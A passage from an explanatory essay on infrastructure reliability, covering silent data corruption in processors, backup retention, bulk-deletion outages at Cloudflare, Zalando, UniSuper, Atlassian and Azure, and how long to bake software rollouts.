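A processor can also corrupt data when the program is correct, by computing a wrong answer and reporting no error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook. The program calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and on one machine some sizes came out as zero, so the program skipped those files. The machine's logs showed no fault. Several teams eventually traced the error to core 59 of one processor, which calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but calculated 1.1⁵³, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156.

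Such processors are more common than manufacturers' tests suggest. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips in a million at Google cause silent corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also reports a rate of about one in a thousand. For one type of machine, Google found only 12% of the defective servers in the few days of tests before they entered service. It found 29% through tests during service, 49% from patterns in crashes and other suspicious events, and the last 10% through checks inside its own services.

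The typical corrupting processor in Google's tests gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days, so a one-hour test would have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of exposing it. A software release can also trigger a defect that no earlier version did. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) warns that small changes to a program can greatly change how reliable a faulty core is. If one server in 1,000 has such a core, a canary group of 100 servers has only about a 10% chance of including one.

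Meta looks for bad chips in three ways. It runs one set of tests during maintenance, which covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days. It also runs shorter tests alongside ordinary work, which cover the machines in days. A third system searches program crashes for patterns that suggest a bad chip, and it outperforms the tests by 41%.

The most recent method runs an instruction twice in the same program and compares the answers. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) tested it on more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected or known to be defective, and found 39% more faulty servers than checks on the same programs' final results did. Only one of the servers analysed in detail failed a test of a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences to fail, sometimes whole programs, which helps explain why factory tests miss them. The method cannot catch a processor that gives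 the same wrong answer every time, so it might have missed core 59.

The chips that train AI models have the same problem. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million hours of chip time during training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Most set off none of the usual alarms. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports that standard short tests missed over 60% of the defective chips, and that faults often developed with age. So a chip that passes every test on arrival may still corrupt data later.

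Bacon, in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System*, models how much damage a bad chip does before engineers remove it. Spanner, the Google database he describes, catches corruption several times a week. Suppose a chip produces R faults a day, a share E of them corrupt the database unnoticed, a share D set off a check, and engineers remove the chip after K such warnings. In a slightly simplified form of the model, the chip stays in service for K/(R × D) days, so it causes

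R × E × K/(R × D) = K × E/D corruptions.

R cancels out because a chip that fails ten times as often gets caught ten times sooner. With K = 3, E = 1% and D = 10%, the average is 0.3 corruptions per chip, and doubling D halves it. A check that catches one fault therefore also prevents later ones, because the chip is removed sooner. This doesn't apply to chips that fail so rarely that the company retires them before catching them. At Google, removal took weeks or months.

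### Backups must outlast the detection delay

To restore damaged records exactly, a company needs a copy from before the first damage. It must therefore satisfy

backup retention > detection delay,

where retention is the time it keeps each backup.

Suppose the shop makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. A faulty release begins to damage records on day 0, and someone notices on day 45. The oldest remaining backup dates from day 15 and already contains 15 days of damage. The last clean one, from the night before day 0, expired on day 29. If the shop kept backups for 60 days, it would still have that one for another 14 days.

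Engineers need those spare days to work out when the damage started, because old backups keep expiring while they look. As soon as someone finds corruption, the company should stop deleting backups. The onset delay is not part of the inequality, because a dormant fault damages nothing and backups made before it is triggered are clean.

Google has found that most account hijackings and data integrity problems come to light within 60 days, so keeping only 30 days of backups is risky. Meta's slower hardware tests could also take longer than that to find a bad chip. Keeping a year of nightly backups is expensive, but 30 nightly and 12 monthly backups cover the same year with 42 copies instead of 365. With monthly backups, however, the newest clean copy may be a month older than the first damage. Long retention can also conflict with promises to erase data that users delete.

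Google Music's 161,000 missing files show another gap. No retention period can help with data that a fault destroys before the first backup.

### Replicas and later changes

Large databases usually keep several live copies, or replicas, in different places. Replicas protect against fires and broken disks, but Google warns that they are no substitute for backups. If a program writes a wrong value or deletes a row, the database copies the change to every replica, probably before anyone can react.

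Replicas do help when the damage happens below the level at which the database copies changes. If a bad chip corrupts one replica's stored data, the others still hold the right values. Spanner compares its replicas once a week by default, and an operator destroys the replica that differs and rebuilds it from the rest. The comparison would not detect a wrong name that a program had written to all of them.

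Restoring a clean old backup also erases the genuine changes people have made since. Suppose the shop has a million customer records, the fault damaged 10,000 of them, and customers made genuine changes to 30% of all records during the 45 days. Restoring the whole backup repairs the 10,000 damaged records but loses the genuine changes to 300,000. Engineers can instead restore only the damaged records. If damage and genuine changes are unrelated, about 7,000 of the damaged records have had no other changes, so the old copy is right. The other 3,000 must be repaired individually, because the backup lacks the customer's change and the live record contains the damage.

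Repair takes more work with each day of delay, because programs copy wrong values into invoices, reports and other databases, and repairing the original table does not correct those copies. The old backup may also predate a schema migration. For example, a backup from before step 7 has a Name column that the current program cannot read.

### Integrity checks and restore drills

Companies can meet the inequality by keeping backups longer or by finding damage sooner, and finding it sooner also leaves less to repair. Google runs programs called validators that check whether stored data makes sense. Gmail's developers expect them to reveal inconsistencies within 24 hours. Google Drive's validators check that the files in each folder match the folder's listing, and in 2013 they automatically repaired mismatches that would otherwise have been an emergency.

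Validators are hard to tune, and engineers stop using ones so strict that harmless changes set them off. Google therefore advises checking only the rules whose violation would be disastrous for users. Validators also use a lot of computing resources. A single task reading 700 petabytes at the speed of an ordinary disk connection would take about 80 years, so Google splits such work among many machines. Gmail's largest validator covers its data in 10 to 14 daily portions, so damage can go unseen for up to two weeks. With 30 days of backups, the shop would still have 16 days to restore clean data after a delay that long.

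Checks inside the database shorten the delay further. Spanner calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and recalculates it later to see whether the data has changed. It also stops if search results that should be sorted are out of order. A checksum detects only changes made after it is calculated, so it would not catch a wrong name if the program wrote that name in the first place.

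A backup is useful only if someone can restore it. Google found faults in its own recovery process by testing it regularly. Backups may be empty, for example, or the company may lack the machines to load them. Google recommends automating complete restores and running them continuously. It had rehearsed restoring from tape many times before Gmail lost a large amount of user data in February 2011. Engineers could estimate how long the recovery would take, and they restored more than 99% of the data within that time.

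The Google Music recovery used a tool that staff had tried in an annual drill a few weeks earlier. It still took longer than their two-day estimate, partly because a supplier left out 1,862 of the tapes. Drills usually restore a recent backup, but recovering from slow corruption requires an old one. A company that keeps 60 days of backups should sometimes restore the 60-day-old one and check that its current programs can read it.

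## Bulk deletion and changes that cannot be undone

The Google Music job deleted the wrong files only occasionally, and nobody noticed for a month. Other deletions go wrong in a single run, when a command meant for a few items removes thousands. This triggers no alert because every deletion succeeds.

A bulk command combines an action with a selection of items to act on. Engineers can test the action in advance, but the selection often depends on data that exists only in production. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe a Google engineer who tried to have the disks in one rack of machines erased. A bug made the query select every machine in the network that delivers Google's content to users. Users' queries slowed down, and the manual clean-up took two days. On another occasion, a change in the underlying data made a script for retiring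 old network switches match all the switches that balanced incoming traffic.

A typing mistake can have the same effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes an engineer who followed an established procedure to remove a few servers from Amazon's storage service, but entered one value incorrectly and removed many more.

### Why an empty field often means "all"

Suppose the shop from the canary example wants to delete the accounts of French customers who have not logged in since 2020. If its filter omits the login date, it selects the account of every French customer. If it also omits the country, it selects every account.

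This rule is convenient for reading, because someone who opens a list of orders without a filter expects to see them all. It becomes dangerous when a program uses the same list to decide what to delete.

Some programs instead work from a list of what should exist and delete everything else, so an empty list has the same effect as an empty filter. Ocytko and Roccia (2024), in *Tale of 'metadpata'*, explain how this took the online shop Zalando offline in November 2022. A change to a test account's settings also put a stray "p" into the field name "metadata". The program that managed Zalando's AWS accounts could no longer find the field, treated this as "no accounts", and began to close all of them. It deleted DNS records across the company, which locked most engineers out of the tools needed for the repair. Some engineers copied DNS entries from their own caches before these expired. Zalando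 had earlier sped up its deletions to save money, but the deletion process hit an error partway through, and the shop was back within a few hours.

Automation can also misread a missing value as evidence that deletion is safe. Google once set up a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused, for speed. A year later, an automated system treated the unused disks as a sign that the machines held no data, and wiped them all. Live copies elsewhere saved the data. Google advises caution about automation that relies on such implicit signals of safety.

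### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them. When a customer wanted to remove a block, Cloudflare's staff did it by hand. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare began a safety programme called Code Orange, which included replacing risky manual steps with automated ones. As part of this work, engineers wrote a job that would regularly find blocks awaiting deletion and remove them.

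Tuber and Trumic published the relevant code from both the job and the server that holds the address records. The failure took four steps:

1. The job requested the list of blocks with an option called pending_delete, but gave the option no value.
2. The server was written to return only the blocks awaiting deletion if the option had a value.
3. The value was empty, so the server ignored the option and returned every customer's blocks.
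4. The job treated every block on the list as one to delete.

The new code went live at 17:46 UTC, and the job started ten minutes later. It withdrew the routes to one block after another and deleted the settings that linked each block to Cloudflare's products. Engineers began investigating at 18:13 because the website of Cloudflare's public resolver was returning errors. One of them identified the job and stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn the routes to about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks.

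That is about 22 blocks a minute, so the job would have taken more than three hours. If it had deleted the whole list in one request, every customer would have lost service before any engineer looked. The gradual pace limited the harm, but there was no health gate between blocks, and an engineer had to find the job and switch it off.

Stopping the job did not bring the blocks back, and the damage took three forms:

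| Damage | Who could repair it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routes withdrawn, product settings intact | The customer, from Cloudflare's dashboard, or Cloudflare | Customers from 19:19; Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks at around 20:20 |
| Routes withdrawn, some settings deleted | The customer for some blocks, Cloudflare for the others | Partly from 19:19 |
| Routes withdrawn, all settings deleted | Only Cloudflare, by sending new settings to every machine in its network | By 23:03 |

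About 300 blocks had to wait for that last repair. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours 7 minutes, but its own timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours 7 minutes.

Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but not a job that changed customers' data without customer input. The mock data in its test environment also did not reveal the problem. Hochstein's conjecture that major incidents often involve work meant to improve reliability fits this outage well.

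### UniSuper and Atlassian

The harm in the Cloudflare case began ten minutes after the release, but for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, the delay was a year. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that in early 2023 Google's staff used an internal tool to set up one of the fund's private clouds, a group of servers reserved for a single customer. They left one field blank, so the system applied a default that nobody involved knew about, a fixed term of one year, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

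Google warns customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested one and got no warning. According to CyberInsider, the fund's 620,000 members could not reach their accounts for more than a week. TechSpot dates the full outage from 2 to 15 May 2024. It also reports that UniSuper lost access to its backups, but Google says that backups in its separate storage service survived and helped with the recovery. The deletion was caused by one blank field and a bad default, which a joint statement published by UniSuper (2024) had described as "an unprecedented sequence of events".

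Atlassian, which makes project management software, deleted customers' sites while trying to remove an old add-on from them. According to Atlassian (2022), the team requesting the deletion gave the team carrying it out the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the add-on. The deletion program accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without a warning.

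Atlassian first ran the script on 30 sites, as a canary of sorts, and it worked. The identifiers for those sites predated the misunderstanding and were correct, so the trial tested the script but not the second list. On 5 April 2022 the script ran on that list and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Monitoring detected nothing because the script used the standard deletion process. The first complaint arrived after eight minutes, when about 300 sites had probably been deleted, and Atlassian traced the problem to the script 75 minutes after the run began.

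The script had also deleted the customers' contact details, and they could not file an ordinary support request because that required a valid site address. The outage lasted up to 14 days, and Atlassian restored the last sites on 18 April. Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data.

### One-way and two-way doors

In a 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, its founder Jeff Bezos distinguished two types of decision, one-way doors and two-way doors. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quotes his description of one-way doors as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". He wanted people to make these decisions slowly, with much consultation. Two-way doors are decisions that people can reverse, and he wanted those made quickly.

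Bezos was at least as worried about excess caution as about recklessness. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* quotes his warning that large organisations tend to use the heavy process meant for irreversible decisions on reversible ones too, which makes them slow and discourages experiments. This is a good reason to classify changes by whether they can be undone. If a company demands three approvals for every deletion, even of a temporary file, its engineers will learn to approve requests without checking them.

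Two classes are too few for the cases above, though. Atlassian recovered almost all of the data, which suggests a two-way door, but a customer who waited two weeks for it would probably disagree. Cloudflare's job made some changes that customers could undo from a dashboard and others that took engineers hours to undo. A more useful scheme has four classes and records who can reverse the change and how much time and effort it takes them.

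| Class | Example | Who can reverse it | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | A withdrawn route whose settings are intact | The customer or the network operator | Minutes of work |
| Reversible for a limited time | A deleted site, while a backup from before the deletion exists | The supplier's engineers | Hours to weeks, rising with the number of sites |
| Compensable (a later action makes up for the change without undoing it) | A payment sent to the wrong person | The payer, if the recipient cooperates, or else the payer's own money | The sum itself, plus apologies and disputes |
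| Irreversible | Publication of private medical records, or erasure of the only copy of a file | Nobody | The whole harm |

None of these classes covers the harm a change does before it is reversed. A shop that is offline for an hour loses that hour's sales even if the repair is perfect.

The third column matters most when the person who notices the fault cannot repair it. In May 2023, a clean-up job in Microsoft's Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, ran in southern Brazil. It was meant to delete an old copy of one database, but Data Center Dynamics reports that a typo, hidden in a large set of routine code changes, made it delete the database server along with 17 databases. Microsoft's internal trial had not exposed the typo because there were no such copies there, so the job never ran. According to Techzine, a main reason the recovery took ten hours was that customers could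 not restore such a server themselves and had to leave it to Microsoft's Azure engineers.

### How a change moves between classes

Suppose an engineer at the shop sets the price of a €500 coat to €5. If she corrects it before anyone sees it, the change is exactly reversible. Once 40 people have bought the coat, correcting the price does not change their orders. The change is then only compensable, because other people have acted on it. The shop can cancel the orders and apologise, or deliver the coats and lose €19,800.

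Records held by other companies can also make a deletion hard to undo. Atlassian's first recovery method created a new site for each deleted one and copied the old data into it, which was closer to compensation than to a true reversal. The new sites had new identifiers, but other companies' add-ons had stored the old ones, so staff had to update large amounts of data and coordinate with the makers of the add-ons. The process had about 70 steps and took 48 hours a batch. Atlassian then came closer to a true reversal by recreating the original records with their original identifiers, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours a site.

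How easily a deletion can be undone also depends on its size. Atlassian regularly recovered data for single customers who had deleted it by accident. It had no process for restoring hundreds of sites at once, because each database also held the data of customers who were still working in it. Deleting 883 sites was therefore much harder to reverse than deleting one by the same method. A company that tests an operation on only one item can wrongly classify the bulk version as easy to reverse.

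A deletion stops being reversible when the last clean backup expires, so an engineer should ask which class a change will be in by the time someone is likely to notice a mistake. Google could have corrected UniSuper's blank field at any point in the year before the deletion, but nobody noticed it until the deletion happened.

### Previews and mandatory filters

The simplest protection against an empty filter is to reject it. Google's *Criteria-based delete*, a design rule for programming interfaces, says that most interfaces should delete only items that the caller names individually. Where deletion by filter is unavoidable, the rule requires the request to have a filter field and a field called "force".

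According to Google Cloud's *Method*, one Google service that stores records of what visitors do on a website rejects bulk deletion requests with an empty filter. Unless the caller sets "force" to true, the service only returns the number of records it would delete. A similar Google service has the same field but does not support it yet, and Google Cloud warns that every bulk deletion request there permanently deletes the records. An engineer who relies on previews in the first service could lose data in the second.

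A preview also helps only if its reader knows what to expect. If each of Atlassian's sites had one copy of the add-on, a preview reporting 883 deletions would have looked right unless it specified that they were deletions of sites. Nobody reads a preview from a scheduled job like Cloudflare's. The job could instead compare the number of deletions with its own history and stop if, for example, it usually removes five blocks a day and is about to remove thousands.

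The selection may also change between the preview and the deletion, a problem that Manning's *Criteria-based deletion* discusses. If the shop previews its inactive accounts on Monday and runs the same filter on Friday, the filter will select accounts that nobody reviewed. Saving Monday's list and deleting only those accounts avoids this, although the shop should still leave out any account whose owner has logged in since Monday.

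Some systems only allow something to be deleted once it is empty. AWS, for example, will not delete a DNS zone that still contains ordinary records. This stops a person who has forgotten what is in the zone, but it does little against a program that empties the zone first, as Zalando's presumably did.

### Delayed deletion

In delayed or "soft" deletion, the system makes an item unavailable but keeps it for a fixed period before destroying it. In November 2022, Atlassian announced that it would suspend sites for 14 days before deleting them, during which administrators could ask for them back. If Atlassian had done this in April, the 883 sites would still have gone offline, but it could probably have restored them within hours.

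A delay before permanent deletion helps catch mistakes only if the item stops working in the meantime. Zalando now blocks network traffic to an account and disconnects its DNS zone for a week before closing it. Engineers call this a "scream test", because anyone who still depends on the account will complain.

A waiting period protects only against mistakes that someone notices before it ends, so a week is too short for anything that people use once a quarter. Backups have the same limit. Longer periods cost more, which creates pressure to shorten them, as with Zalando's faster deletions. After its outage, Zalando stopped automatically deleting resources that cost little to keep. It watches each account's costs over the previous seven days and deletes resources by hand when the costs pass a threshold.

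Delayed deletion also depends on the job that deletes the items after the wait. Cloudflare already kept a separate table of blocks awaiting deletion, but the job that carried out the final deletion was faulty. A waiting period for each item cannot protect against a job that deletes items without checking whether they have waited.

### Limits on rate and share

A rate limit caps how many items a program may change in a given time, and a share limit caps the proportion of the total. Google has run a central service since 2009 that its automated systems must consult before they act on machines. Perot and Schulman give the example of a rule that allows at most 1% of the load balancers in a data centre to be retired each hour. Other rules stop further approvals if recent ones caused trouble. Under the same 1% hourly limit, Cloudflare's job could have withdrawn at most 43 blocks in the first hour,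 instead of 1,100 in 50 minutes.

The limiter should be a separate program, because if the deletion job enforces its own limit, one bug can break both the job and the limit. Google argues that an independently built limiter is unlikely to fail at the same time as the automation it restrains. The limiter can also cover restarts and software releases.

Slowing deletions down helps only if someone notices the fault in the extra time. If Atlassian's script had deleted one site a minute, it would have deleted about 75 sites by the time staff traced the complaints to it. That estimate is optimistic, because fewer deletions would have produced fewer complaints and a slower investigation.

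A limit can also fail because it counts the wrong unit. Azure's job deleted one server, and Google's system deleted one private cloud, so a limit on the number of deletions would have allowed both. Atlassian had more than 200,000 customers, so a limit of 1% an hour would have let its script delete all 775 customers' sites without a pause. A limit based on what the item contains, or on how many people use it, would work better but is harder to calculate. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) reports that after the outage that year, AWS slowed its removal tool and stopped it from taking any part of the storage service below the capacity it needs. A minimum like this protects a service however an engineer words the command.

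Limits also slow legitimate work. Engineers sometimes need to update every machine quickly to close a security hole, so Google's service allows overrides, which expire automatically. Each override bypasses the protection. The limiter's own settings can also be wrong, so Google releases changes to the limiter slowly and keeps a button that switches it off.

### A second approver

Requiring another person's approval can catch mistakes and makes deliberate sabotage harder. It failed in several of these cases because the reviewers looked at the wrong thing. Atlassian's reviewers checked which deletion function the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. At Azure, the typo was in a change with many mechanical edits. Cloudflare's review focused on the steps customers would take.

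An approver can judge "delete these 883 customer sites" much more easily than a script and a column of identifiers. Google similarly recommends approving narrow, specific actions instead of granting broad access. Zalando now automatically compares each creation or removal of a critical resource with the original request, and requires approval from the account's owner. The owner is a better approver than another engineer on the same team because the owner knows whether the account is still in use.

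Approvers may also feel unable to refuse. Google says engineers may hesitate to reject a request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk, and advises companies to make sure that approvers can say no before building an approval system. It also suggests having an independent team audit some or all approvals afterwards. Audits may discourage careless approvals, but they come too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

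## How long to wait when the delay of a failure is unknown

In October 2025, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for carrying web traffic, waited about a minute between stages of a configuration rollout. On 29 October it received a configuration that took about five minutes to crash a server, so every stage passed its health check and the rollout was nearly finished before any server crashed.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

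A valid series of customer settings had passed through two versions of Microsoft's management software, which between them produced a configuration that the servers could not handle. Microsoft's final review, reproduced in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), gives these times (UTC):

- 15:35: the faulty configuration came into existence.
- 15:36: it reached a pre-production stage.
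- 15:39: most of the network's sites had it.
- 15:41: the pre-production servers began to crash.
- 15:43: the protection system blocked all further changes.
- 15:45: servers were crashing at every site.

Tiwari and colleagues explain where the five minutes came from. Each server loaded the new configuration, reported success, and only later freed the memory that the old one had used. This clean-up was asynchronous, meaning that the server did it in the background without waiting for it to finish. It contained a counting bug that crashed the process that managed all the others on the server.

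The gate at each stage also rechecked the earlier stages, but this missed the crash because the rollout moved on before the crash appeared. Waiting six minutes after the pre-production stage would have been enough to catch it.

By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as its last known good copy. Engineers decided that older copies were also too risky, removed the bad settings by hand, and started sending out the edited version at 17:40. Servers restarted slowly because a defect had made them discard their stored copies of customers' settings. According to Tiwari and colleagues, rebuilding these copies took about 4.5 hours because each server had to process the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again. The outage ended at 00:05.

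According to the final review, the safety checks ran and the configuration passed them. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* gives a different cause, quoting an early statement from Microsoft that a software defect had let the change skip the checks.

The same checks had worked on 7 October, when they stopped faulty settings produced by a software defect. On 9 October, engineers tried to clear out the stuck settings by hand, using a method that bypassed the protection. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) puts the start of the clean-up at 07:30, the first harm to customers at 07:50 and the first detection at 08:13. Microsoft's preliminary review, copied by Boltrics (2025), reports peak failure rates of about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe, with delays elsewhere as the surviving sites took on the extra traffic. A longer bake time would not have helped, because the clean-up did not go through the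 gates.

Microsoft now sends clean-ups through the same stages as other changes. Its other fixes, including longer waits, increased the time a worldwide change takes to about 45 minutes.

The 45 minutes were partly a temporary measure. Each server now runs an extra process, called the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration before the processes that serve customers do. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it deliberately faulty settings. It crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and no customer noticed. By March, Microsoft had cut the worldwide time to about 20 minutes and was aiming for 15. Shortening the wait is reasonable for faults in loading a configuration, because these now appear within a few seconds. But the Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so catching a fault that appears only with real requests would still depend on the bake time.

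### More machines or more time

Let F(b) be the chance that a machine with the fault fails within a bake time b. If n machines fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them reveals the fault is

1 − (1 − F(b))^n.

Suppose F(b), the chance that a machine running the faulty change fails during the bake, is 0.1% for a one-hour bake. If machines fail independently, a canary of ten machines has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and a canary of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If a common trigger makes all the machines fail together, the chance is 0.1% for either canary.

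When independent failures arrive at a steady rate, engineers can test on more machines instead of waiting longer, because a thousand machines for one hour give the same evidence as ten machines for a hundred hours. This doesn't work if a fault needs time to develop. On 29 October F(1 minute) was zero, so a larger first stage would have looked just as healthy. Adding machines also wouldn't shorten the wait for a memory leak that takes two days to fill a server.

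Most real faults fall between the two formulas, because servers in one region share peak hours, data and often customers. If 1,000 canary machines are spread across five regions, and each region as a whole has a 10% chance of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Adding a sixth region would raise this to 47%, but adding another thousand machines in the same five regions would not change it.

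Faults with a common trigger also do more damage. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Brooker (2022) gives the example of a machine that is down for one month a year and so works 92% of the time. With two such machines, either of which can carry the load, the service is up 99.3% of the time if they fail independently and 92% if they fail together. Brooker, an AWS engineer who once wrote the company's internal guidance on this subject, considers software releases one of the main reasons that machines fail together.

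### What a quiet hour rules out

Suppose 1,000 canary machines run for an hour and none fails. If failures occur at a steady rate r per machine-hour, the chance of seeing none in that hour is e^(−1,000r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.003. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, N machine-hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

A rate of 0.003 failures per machine-hour would mean 300 failures an hour across 100,000 machines. The test cannot exclude a rate that high, though it doesn't suggest that the rate is that high. To bring the limit down to three failures an hour across the whole fleet, the company would need 100,000 machine-hours without a failure, which takes 1,000 machines just over four days. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the failure. It is easier to justify if the software could write a wrong bank balance, which remains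 after the failure, than if a web server could crash and lose a few requests before restarting.

When all machines share a trigger, N is only the number of hours, because a thousand machines exposed to the same event provide no more evidence of how often it happens than one machine does. One hour without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only events that happen every 20 minutes or more often on average. Engineers would have to wait three months to rule out, with the same confidence, an event that happens once a month.

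### When another hour stops paying

Statistics alone can't settle the bake time, since more waiting always gives more evidence. Engineers also have to weigh the cost of the delay.

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of containing a latent fault. No such fault becomes visible in the first hour, and after that the share still hidden after t hours is 1/t, so half remain hidden after two hours and a tenth after ten. If the fault reaches the whole fleet, the company loses €1,000,000. Each hour of delay costs €500.

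Imagine 10,000 releases like this one, of which 200 are faulty. After four quiet hours, 50 of the faulty ones are still hidden among 9,800 sound ones, so the chance that a given quiet release is faulty has dropped to about 0.5%. Hidden faults are then appearing at a rate of 1/t, or a quarter an hour. Another hour of waiting is therefore worth roughly

€1,000,000 × 0.0051 × 1/4 ≈ €1,270,

which is more than the €500 it costs. In general the value of waiting, per hour, is

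1,000,000 × 0.02 / (0.98t + 0.02) × 1/t.

This falls to €500 at about 6.4 hours, when the company should go ahead. Roughly one latent fault in six will still be hidden.

How long to wait depends heavily on how the delays are distributed, which is normally unknown. In the table, the 2% chance and both costs stay the same and only the distribution of delays changes.

| How latent faults show themselves | Best wait | Share still hidden at the end of it |
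|---|---|---|
| Share hidden after t hours is 1/t² | 4.3 hours | 5% |
| Share hidden is 1/t | 6.4 hours | 16% |
| Share hidden is 1/√t | 7.4 hours | 37% |
| Half of those remaining appear each day | 5.1 hours | 86% |
| Half of those remaining appear each week | None | 100% |
| All appear at hour 30 | 30 hours | 0% |
| All appear at hour 48 | None | 100% |

The company should wait less when faults take longer to appear. If half of them take more than a week, an hour of waiting saves only about €80, so it is cheaper to release at once and spend the money on finding and reversing the fault sooner.

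The last two rows also show where an hour-by-hour calculation goes wrong. If every fault appears at hour 30, each of the first 29 hours saves nothing, so an engineer who compares each hour's cost with its saving will stop immediately. But waiting all 30 hours costs €15,000 and avoids an expected loss of €20,000. The break-even point for a known, fixed delay is 40 hours.

The best wait also grows with the size of the possible loss. With a share of 1/t still hidden, a loss of €100 million would lengthen it from 6.4 hours to about 64. This is a reason to give a change to a payment system a longer bake than a change to a help page, even if both go through the same pipeline.

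Brooker thinks the length of the wait should be based on data about how long a system's real problems take to detect and on what its customers expect. That is sensible, but incident records understate long delays, because a fault that will appear next year is not in this year's records. A company that fits a curve to its own history will tend to conclude that most faults appear quickly.

### Onset delays in real cases

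Some recent faults appeared within an ordinary bake time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update to an internal service in Sweden on 29 September 2026. The update emptied the service's caches at the busiest time of day, so the service sent its lookups to another system, whose traffic rose about twentyfold. Customers' requests to AI models began to fail 25 minutes after the update started. Engineers traced the extra traffic to the update only after they had restored the service, nearly seven hours after the update began. A gate that monitored only the updated service might well have passed the update.

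The table sets this case beside others from earlier sections.

| Case | From the change to the first harm | What set off the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's route leak, January 2026 | None | The change itself |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | 6 minutes | A background clean-up |
| Cloudflare's deletion of address blocks, February 2026 | 10 minutes | The first run of a scheduled job |
| Azure's AI services in Sweden, September 2026 | 25 minutes | Empty caches at peak traffic |
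| The .de signing key, May 2026 | 3 days | The first use of the key |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 14 days | A policy with blank fields |
| Cloudflare's resolver, July 2025 | 38 days | A test location for an unused service |
| Microsoft's email and office services, November 2026 | About 4 months | Maintenance at peak traffic |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 142 days | The first rule to use field 21 |
| UniSuper, May 2024 | About a year | The end of a default term |
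| HPE's drives | 3 years 270 days | An hour counter reaching its limit |
| Chromecast, March 2025 | About 10 years | The expiry of a certificate |

A day's wait would have been long enough for the harm to appear in only the top four cases in the table. The table is a biased sample, since faults that a gate caught in its first hour rarely became news. In Microsoft's experience with Gandalf, most catastrophic faults appeared within an hour of the rollout, which suggests that short delays are far more common than they are in the table. Together, the table and Microsoft's experience suggest that the first few hours of a bake catch many faults, and that extending it from one day to three catches far fewer additional ones.

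A longer wait can help when the trigger comes from outside. If Google had kept its new quota check in one region for 14 days, the policy with blank fields would have crashed only that region. At €500 an hour, though, a two-week wait costs €168,000 per release, and the company would have to pay that even for releases that have no defect. A longer wait would only have postponed the .de key failure, because DENIC's own next step triggered it.

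Another team's rollout can also trigger a delayed failure. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's review of a bug in Azure App Service, which hosts customers' websites. The bug stopped the service from automatically retrying certain requests when a customer's site started up, and it went unnoticed until a separate operating-system rollout left some machines only partly set up. Customers then had intermittent errors for three weeks. A release's bake time can catch such a bug only if it happens to overlap with the other team's change.

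### How long operators wait

Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises customers to measure bake times "in hours and days rather than minutes". Microsoft does this for much of its own software. For example, it promises at least 24 hours between the production phases of updates to API Management, its service for managing companies' programming interfaces (*Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances*). Front Door's one-minute waits applied only to customers' settings.

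Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says a canary usually runs for a few hours to a day and is meant to catch only acute problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Spotify looks for subtler harm later, when 10% or more of users have the change and the samples are larger.

The most complete schedule comes from a paper AWS wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. A typical change waits an hour on the first machine, 12 hours in the first region, and two to four hours after each later wave of regions. It reaches all regions in four or five business days, though changes to critical services take longer. AWS starts in a region with few requests to limit the harm, then moves to a busy one, where customers are likely to use all the new code.

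The waits in such a schedule add up because the first region keeps running the change while it spreads. By the time the last region gets the change, the first has run it for several days. The early waits are therefore the most useful, so AWS makes them longer than the later ones. The schedule also depends on engineers watching the early regions until the rollout ends, because a fault that appears there on day three is a reason to stop the last wave.

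Counting hours is only a rough measure, so Amazon also requires a minimum number of requests. Brooker points out that usage changes with the time of day and the season, so engineers have to specify which requests count, and they may not know that in advance. A 12-hour bake that starts at 6 p.m. mostly tests nighttime usage. A full day covers the daily cycle, and testing a weekly report takes a week.

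### What waiting costs

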